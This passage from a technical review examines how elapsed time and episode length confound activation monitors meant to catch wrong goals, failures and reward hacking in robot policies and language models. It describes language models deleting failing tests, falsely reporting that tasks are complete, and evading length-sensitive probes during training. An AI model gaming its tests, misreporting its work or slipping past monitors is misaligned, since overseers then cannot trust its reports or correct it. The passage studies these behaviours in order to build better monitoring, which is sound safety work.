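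Editing the weights worked better. The researchers trained copies of the agent further with different rewards, such as a reward only for killing cows, then transplanted some of each copy's weights into the original agent. Transplanting between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million weights (0.01% to 1%) was enough for the original to match the retrained copy's average score on the new reward over 1,000 episodes.

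Extra training can teach a new behaviour as well as redirect an existing one, so this does not show that the original agent had a goal setting that the weights changed. Each goal also needed its own weights, and the rewards covered activities that were already useful in the game. The researchers interpret the result as strengthened reflexes tied to particular goals, and see no sign of long-range reasoning that they could direct at an arbitrary goal. A transplant might also raise the total return by helping the agent survive longer, which would give it more time to find cows. The number of cows killed per hundred steps would be a useful check on this.

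### Using sparse features as a reward

If a feature's activity helped to cause success, choosing actions that increase it should make the agent succeed more often. In 2026, *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* reported a negative result from a simulated test of this idea on Octo-Base, a robot policy. The policy's sparse-autoencoder features varied with the task and its phase, and in a small pilot they were associated with the outcome. The researchers turned these features into a score, generated several candidate action sequences, and had the robot carry out the highest-scoring one. This method changes which actions the robot takes without editing its activations.

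The chosen actions scored much higher than random candidates, but the robot did not succeed more often.

| How the robot's actions were chosen | Successful episodes |
|---|---|
| Octo's usual procedure | 4 of 4 |
| The researchers' own sampler, without the feature score | 3 of 4 |
| Highest score from the sparse features | 1 of 4 |
| Random candidate | 1 of 4 |
| Highest score from random features | 1 of 4 |

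A feature that tracks the phase of a task could produce this pattern, because an action may make the scene look further along without bringing the robot closer to finishing. But four episodes per method are far too few to establish this explanation. If the feature score had no effect compared with the researchers' sampler, a gap of three against one or larger would still appear about half the time (Fisher's exact test, treating the episodes as independent). The two random methods did just as badly, so choosing among candidates may have hurt the robot's performance, whatever the score measured. The test also used only episodes in which Octo already succeeded, so the feature score could not improve on the usual procedure.

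## What the confound does to monitors

If a monitor relies on features that track elapsed time or task progress, it may flag slow episodes instead of episodes with the wrong goal. It can still score well in tests, because wrong-goal episodes are often slow.

### From feature to alarm

Suppose a monitor reads one feature of the mouse at every step. It combines the readings so far into a score, for example by keeping the highest one, and sounds an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Researchers usually set the threshold so that only a small share of correct episodes, such as 5%, would trigger an alarm.

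Elapsed time can affect a monitor at every stage. The feature itself may rise with the step count. A running maximum tends to be higher in longer episodes. The threshold reflects how long correct episodes lasted when the researchers set it, so it may be too low for an environment where they last longer. The labels can also correlate with time. If wrong-goal episodes run longer, almost all the late steps in the training data come from them, and a probe can learn to detect how late a step is.

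The usual way of scoring a monitor also lets episode length affect the results. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) counts a failure as detected if the alarm sounds at any step, and a success as correctly passed only if it never sounds. Longer episodes therefore have more chances to trigger an alarm. If noise has an independent 1% chance of triggering the alarm at each step, the alarm will sound in 9.6% of 10-step episodes and 33% of 40-step episodes. The first alarm also sets the detection time, so a chance alarm early in a failed episode counts as an early detection.

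### What a slowness alarm catches

Suppose an agent pursues the wrong goal in 50 of 1,000 episodes, and 40 of those are slow. Of the 950 correct episodes, 95 are also slow. A monitor whose feature tracks only elapsed time flags every slow episode. The second column shows the same monitor after a move to larger mazes, where 475 of the correct episodes are slow.

| | Original mazes | Larger mazes |
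|---|---|---|
| Wrong-goal episodes with an alarm | 40 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| Correct episodes with an alarm | 95 of 950 | 475 of 950 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 40 of 135 (30%) | 40 of 515 (8%) |
| AUROC of the alarm | 0.85 | 0.65 |

In the original mazes, 30% of the episodes that the monitor flags involve a wrong goal, six times the 5% base rate. In the larger mazes, flagged episodes are hardly more likely to involve a wrong goal than episodes picked at random. The monitor detects 80% of wrong goals in both, so a test that measures only the detection rate would miss the decline.

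The monitor also misses all 10 fast wrong-goal episodes. These may be the most worrying, because a competent agent may reach the wrong place quickly.

A monitor that reads a real goal feature might sound an alarm in 80% of wrong-goal episodes and 10% of correct ones, whether they are fast or slow. In the original mazes it would match the slowness alarm, with 135 alarms, 40 of them right, and an AUROC of 0.85. But it would catch 8 of the 10 fast wrong-goal episodes, and larger mazes would not affect it.

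### Reading a robot's goal

*Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model*, by Srivastava and Aqlan, tests a monitor meant to detect the wrong goal rather than failure in general. The robot policy was a version of OpenVLA trained on ten tasks that share one simulated scene, so the robot can identify its task only from the instruction. They labelled each run with the first task whose completion condition held for five steps, or as a stall if the robot completed none.

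The researchers trained a probe on ordinary runs to predict, from the activations at each step, how the run would end. The monitor's score is the log-probability of the most likely forbidden outcome minus that of the most likely allowed one. The monitor raises an alarm when the score stays above a threshold for ten consecutive steps. The researchers set the threshold so that at most 10% of compliant ordinary runs would trigger an alarm within 60 steps. They judged every monitor 60 steps after the start or after a change of instruction. This limits the extra chances that long runs have to trigger an alarm, but runs that finished sooner still had fewer.

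In 285 runs, the researchers changed the instruction partway through to another task with the same object. The robot followed the new instruction in 99 runs, stalled in 163 and completed a wrong task in 23. How often it complied ranged from none of 24 runs to all 24, depending on the pair of tasks, and it complied less often when the change came later. A baseline that uses only the task pair and the time of the change could therefore predict the outcome well. The table shows how well this baseline and several monitors identified runs in which the robot did not follow the new instruction.

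| Predictor | AUROC, all pairs together | AUROC within a pair (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Task pair and time of the change | 0.96 | 0.76 (0.63–0.87) |
| Goal probe, layer 32 | 0.94 | 0.88 (0.81–0.95) |
| Probe on camera images and instruction | 0.92 | 0.87 (0.78–0.94) |
| Object and gripper positions from the simulator | 0.90 | 0.79 (0.66–0.87) |
| Probe that predicts success | 0.87 | 0.74 (0.63–0.87) |
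| Goal probe, layer 4 | 0.81 | 0.67 (0.55–0.81) |
| Uncertainty of the robot's actions | 0.77 | 0.59 (0.49–0.68) |

No monitor beats the baseline when all pairs are pooled. Most of the baseline's score comes from which pair a run belongs to, since a predictor given only that information scores 0.91, or 0.87 on held-out runs. Within a pair, the baseline can use only the time of the change, and the layer-32 probe beats it by an estimated 0.13 (95% interval −0.01 to +0.26). This result favours the probe but doesn't rule out that timing alone does as well.

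The probe on camera images and instructions, which uses nothing from inside OpenVLA, performs about as well as the layer-32 probe. The estimated difference is 0.02, with an interval from −0.02 to +0.06. OpenVLA may well encode its goal, but access to the network did not detectably improve this monitor.

The results support monitoring the goal over predicting failure. Within pairs, the goal probe outperformed the success probe by 0.13 (interval 0.04 to 0.25). On 17 of the runs in which the robot completed a wrong task, the goal probe had an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.75 for the success probe and 0.67 for action uncertainty.

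### Why the monitor flagged stalled runs

In another 120 runs, the instruction was a prohibition, such as "do not put the bowl on the stove". The robot did the forbidden task in 95 of them and stalled in the other 25. The goal monitor flagged all 120, including the 25 in which the robot did nothing forbidden.

The probe had learned to read the task named in the instruction. In the ordinary runs, the robot either completed the named task or stalled, never completing a different one, so the named task and the pursued task matched in the training data. Adding "not" barely changed the probe's output. It gave the named task a probability of at least 0.73 under "X", "not X" and "please X" in every layer tested up to layer 28. A rule that flags every instruction containing a prohibition would have caught the same 120 runs.

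In some of these false alarms, the robot may have been pursuing the forbidden task. It stalled in 21% of the runs with a prohibition and 22% of the ordinary ones, so many of the 25 stalled runs could have been failed attempts at that task. The labels record what the robot completed, so they can't show what it was attempting when it stalled.

The editing experiments show why a monitor's accuracy does not establish that editing the token it reads will redirect the robot. At layer 8, the words of the instruction determined almost all of the robot's first action. From layer 16 onward, most of that influence had moved to the last token of the prompt, which the monitor reads. But patching this token once at layer 16 redirected none of 18 runs. OpenVLA writes each movement as a series of tokens, and the patch changed only the first because the later ones could still draw on the unedited instruction.

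Adding fixed vectors to the instruction's tokens at layer 8 redirected 12 of 18 runs. At layers 12 to 20, fixed vectors and one-time patches redirected none of 158 runs. Patching every action token at layer 24 redirected 15 of 18. These experiments cover only one policy in one scene. The samples are also small, and zero successes in 18 runs is compatible with a true success rate of up to 18%.

### Failure monitors for robots

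Ahmed and colleagues call their failure monitor MIND, short for Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Diagnosis. For each named sparse-autoencoder unit, it records whether the unit is on, how often it has been on over the last 4, 16 and 64 frames, and how often it has switched on or off. It does not receive the step number. A logistic model turns the recorded values into a score, and the monitor raises an alarm when the score stays above a threshold for three consecutive frames.

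Time can still affect the score through the labels. Every frame of a successful run is a negative example. In a failed run, the positive examples begin at the failure onset, which is the last time the robot dropped the object or a deadline, whichever comes first. The deadline is the step by which 90% of successful runs had reached the stage that the failed run never reached. Positive frames therefore tend to come late, when most successful runs have ended, so units that track time or progress would help the model recognise them.

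On three groups of OpenVLA tasks, MIND's AUROC was 1.00, 0.89 and 0.92. On π0.5 in simulation, it caught 99% of 77 failures and gave false alarms in 3% of 88 successful runs, compared with 95% and 6% for a monitor on the full activations. These figures come from whole runs, so they may partly reflect run length. MIND's early alarms are better evidence that it does more than count steps, since a rule based on length alone reacted much later. Removing the record of past frames lowered the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.81 on one group of OpenVLA tasks and from 0.92 to 0.79 on another, as expected if a lasting lack of progress is a main sign of failure.

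Results were much weaker on the physical robot. The robot failed 11 of 19 attempts to put a pot and its lid on a stove and 14 of 22 attempts to stack cups. The main monitor's AUROC was 0.70 on the stove task and 0.60 on the cup task, and both intervals included 0.5. Because the operator stopped failing attempts early, only 9% to 14% of a failed attempt's frames showed the failure, compared with 64% to 66% for OpenVLA in simulation.

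The small number of attempts does not seem to be the main problem. When the researchers cut the OpenVLA data to the same numbers of successes and failures, the median AUROC was still between 0.86 and 1.00. The early stops protect the equipment but leave little data on failure to learn from. They also remove the long overruns that make failures easy to detect in simulation, so the simulated scores may not hold for a supervised robot.

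### Warnings before recovery becomes impossible

In *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026) ran OpenVLA 500 times on ten longer tasks. It succeeded in 51.6% of the runs, and every failed run lasted until the 520-step limit. The researchers trained a separate failure predictor for each step, using either raw activations or sparse-autoencoder features averaged over the previous 40 steps.

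A step counter is useless to such a predictor at any single step. But the main AUROCs, 0.80 for raw activations and 0.81 for sparse features, pool all the steps of the test runs. Nearly every run still going at a late step will fail, so the late predictors may give all of them high scores, and the pooled AUROCs would then partly reflect elapsed time. The researchers also compared accuracy at each step with a baseline that always predicts the more common outcome, and their predictors beat it only in the early and middle steps.

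A warning is useful only if someone can still act on it. To find when recovery became impossible, the researchers restored saved simulator states and ran the policy four times from each. They defined the point of no return as the first tested moment after which at most 10% of continuations succeeded, which with four continuations means none. This estimate also depends on time, because each continuation had only the steps left in the original run. With fewer than 100 steps left, 0.2% of continuations succeeded, compared with 18% to 23% when 200 were left. The researchers therefore excluded points of no return after step 420 from their test of early prediction.

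That test compared 25 failures before their point of no return with successes at the same times. The sparse features had an AUROC of 0.71 (interval 0.62 to 0.79). This comparison controls for elapsed time but not for the task, and OpenVLA's success rate ranged from 12% to 80% across the ten tasks. A new calculation from those rates shows that a predictor scoring each run only by its task's failure rate would have an AUROC of 0.70 over all 500 runs. The samples differ, so the two numbers are not directly comparable, but the monitor may mostly have detected hard tasks. Comparing failures with successes within each task would test this.

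Differences in task and run length also complicate the search for individual failure features. The researchers scored each run by a feature's highest 40-step average, which gives long failed runs more chances at a high value. For three of the features most associated with failure, the 30 highest-scoring runs all came from one task, placing two moka pots on a stove. Each set contained 29 failures, but 30 random runs of that task would contain about 26. Feature 480 is a better candidate because its 30 highest-scoring runs also contained 29 failures but came from four tasks. Its value was high while the robot stayed nearly motionless by an object, so it may detect a lack of progress.

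Comparing the thresholds shows the drawbacks of early warnings. "Useful warnings" are failures in which an alarm came before the point of no return, and the lead is the median number of steps from the alarm to that point.

| Failure probability needed for an alarm | False alarms among successes | Useful warnings among failures | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% | 88% | 190 steps |
| 0.7 | 25% | 55% | 160 steps |
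| 0.9 | 14% | 33% | 70 steps |

### Monitors for reward hacking

Reward hacking is when a language model exploits a flaw in how a task is scored instead of doing the task, for example by deleting a test that its code fails. In 2026, several groups built activation monitors to detect it. Answer length can confound these monitors too, because cheating can make an answer shorter or longer, and the activations carry information about token position.

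*HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed controls. It collected 173,561 attempts by the model Qwen3-8B at programming problems, and each attempt had up to three turns of writing and testing code. Its main score is the average of the AUROCs computed within each of 239 problems, so a monitor gains nothing by recognising problems that invite cheating. The best monitor, which also uses features of the finished files, scored 0.997. The paper also reports AUROC within groups of attempts that share the same problem and final turn, which controls for how many turns an attempt took.

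Neither control holds the length of the final turn constant, and that turn can reach 600 tokens. One part of the monitor averages the eight highest token readings, and this average tends to rise with the number of tokens even when the readings are noise. To test early detection, the researchers applied the monitor at 10% to 90% of the final turn's length, positions they defined after the fact.

Jiang and colleagues also show that a monitor's performance depends heavily on how its training examples are labelled. On problems where the model could edit the tests, monitors trained to detect only successful cheating had AUROCs between 0.133 and 0.650 for detecting attempts. Monitors trained on all attempts had AUROCs between 0.962 and 0.998. A monitor for the mouse could fail in the same way if only episodes that reach the corner count as wrong-goal examples, because a mouse that heads for the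 corner and gets lost would be labelled as behaving correctly.

Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, averaged a sparse-feature score over all tokens. This average can still change with length because the score drifted during reasoning. It fell in a Llama model and rose late in a Qwen model, so longer reasoning could lower the Llama average and raise the Qwen average. The researchers compared reasoning of 64 to 512 tokens in bins of 64 tokens, which describes the drift but does not remove it from the final score.

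Asking for written reasoning also raised the score of some models trained partly on examples of reward hacking. In models trained without such examples, the score stayed low and stable, which is evidence against position alone causing the rise. The paper has no baseline that uses length alone. Its probe was also trained to distinguish texts written by two versions of a model, so any other difference between the versions, including a habit of writing longer answers, could have helped separate them.

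In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), probes that averaged activations or read only the last token were very sensitive to response length, and the model evaded them as its responses grew during training. The researchers switched to a probe that learns which tokens to weight. *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* (2026) keeps all steps of an episode on the same side of each training and test split and reports the gain over the base rate. The split and the base-rate comparison are useful safeguards, but a length signal could pass both.

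*Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a direction found by comparing simple synthetic code examples. The internet texts that activated it most were about gaming speed tests and hiding information. Episode length cannot explain this, since the texts were not agent episodes. The result supports the paper's interpretation of the direction, but it does not measure how readings change over a long run.

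In *MCAIR*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) trained a related monitor to detect when agents falsely report finishing a task. It combines activations from the first step, the last few steps and the final report. The training data were 3,210 episodes from three language models, and the reported AUROCs range from 0.909 to 0.934. To plot how risk develops during an episode, the researchers aligned steps by their relative position, so the curves do not hold elapsed time fixed.

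### When a clock is good enough

Elapsed time is a legitimate predictor if the monitor is meant only to detect failure or delay. A robot that has taken twice as long as usual probably needs help, whatever its goal. A clock adds almost no overhead, needs no access to the network, and is easy for an operator to understand. In the instruction-switching experiment, a late change of instruction made the robot less likely to comply, so an operator who ignored the timing would make worse predictions.

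Time is also useful alongside a real goal feature. In the invented example, the goal monitor would flag 32 of the 40 slow wrong-goal episodes and about 10 of the 95 slow correct ones. If an alarm required both signals, about 77% of its alarms would be correct, compared with 30% for either signal alone. It would miss every fast wrong-goal episode, so the operator should see the two signals separately.

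An alarm's name affects what the operator does. "This episode is overdue" suggests checking whether the mouse is stuck, while "This mouse is pursuing the corner" suggests stopping a mouse that is moving well, and may lead researchers to change how they train it. If the second alarm is actually triggered by elapsed time, those responses will often be wrong.

### Repairs and what they cost

One fix is to let the threshold change with time. At each step, the researcher sets it at, say, the 95th percentile of the feature's values in the correct episodes still running. If the feature only counts steps, the threshold rises with it and the alarm never sounds. In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025), a time-varying threshold gave the best result on one summary measure, while constant thresholds and a more conservative band kept false alarms very low.

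Thresholds for late steps are estimated from few episodes. If 200 correct episodes are available and 20 last until step 30, a single episode makes up the top 5% at that step. Repeated checks also raise the chance of a false alarm. If each check independently had a 5% chance of a false alarm, 87% of correct episodes lasting 40 steps would trigger at least one. The researcher therefore has to control the error rate over the whole episode, which raises the thresholds and delays the alarms.

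Stage-matched negatives address the problem during training. The researcher pairs each wrong-goal example with a correct one from the same step or stage of the task, so that lateness no longer predicts the label. This requires stage labels, which are easy to get in a simulator but harder on a physical robot. As with matching on length, some examples have no match, and part of the goal signal may be lost.

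Reporting the gain over a time-only baseline takes less work, since it usually needs no new episodes. The baseline should also take the task or maze as input and, for a language model, the token position. A small study may have too little data to show whether there is a gain, as happened with the robot's goal probe. Reporting the gain also doesn't change the monitor, so a monitor that relies on time will still fail in larger mazes.

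The most direct check is to test the monitor on episodes where the agent reaches a wrong goal quickly. For the mouse, a researcher can use mazes where the corner is closer than the cheese, and add slow correct episodes from large mazes to measure false alarms. This requires knowing a plausible wrong goal and building levels that distinguish it from the intended one. Such episodes may also be rare, as they were for the robot, which completed a wrong task in only 23 of 285 runs.

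Small tests give only weak evidence about a monitor's miss rate. A monitor that detects 26% of fast wrong-goal episodes would miss ten in a row about 5% of the time, so missing all ten does not show that a monitor is useless. To show with similar confidence that a monitor misses fewer than 5% of these episodes, a researcher would need to test it on 59 of them and see it detect every one.
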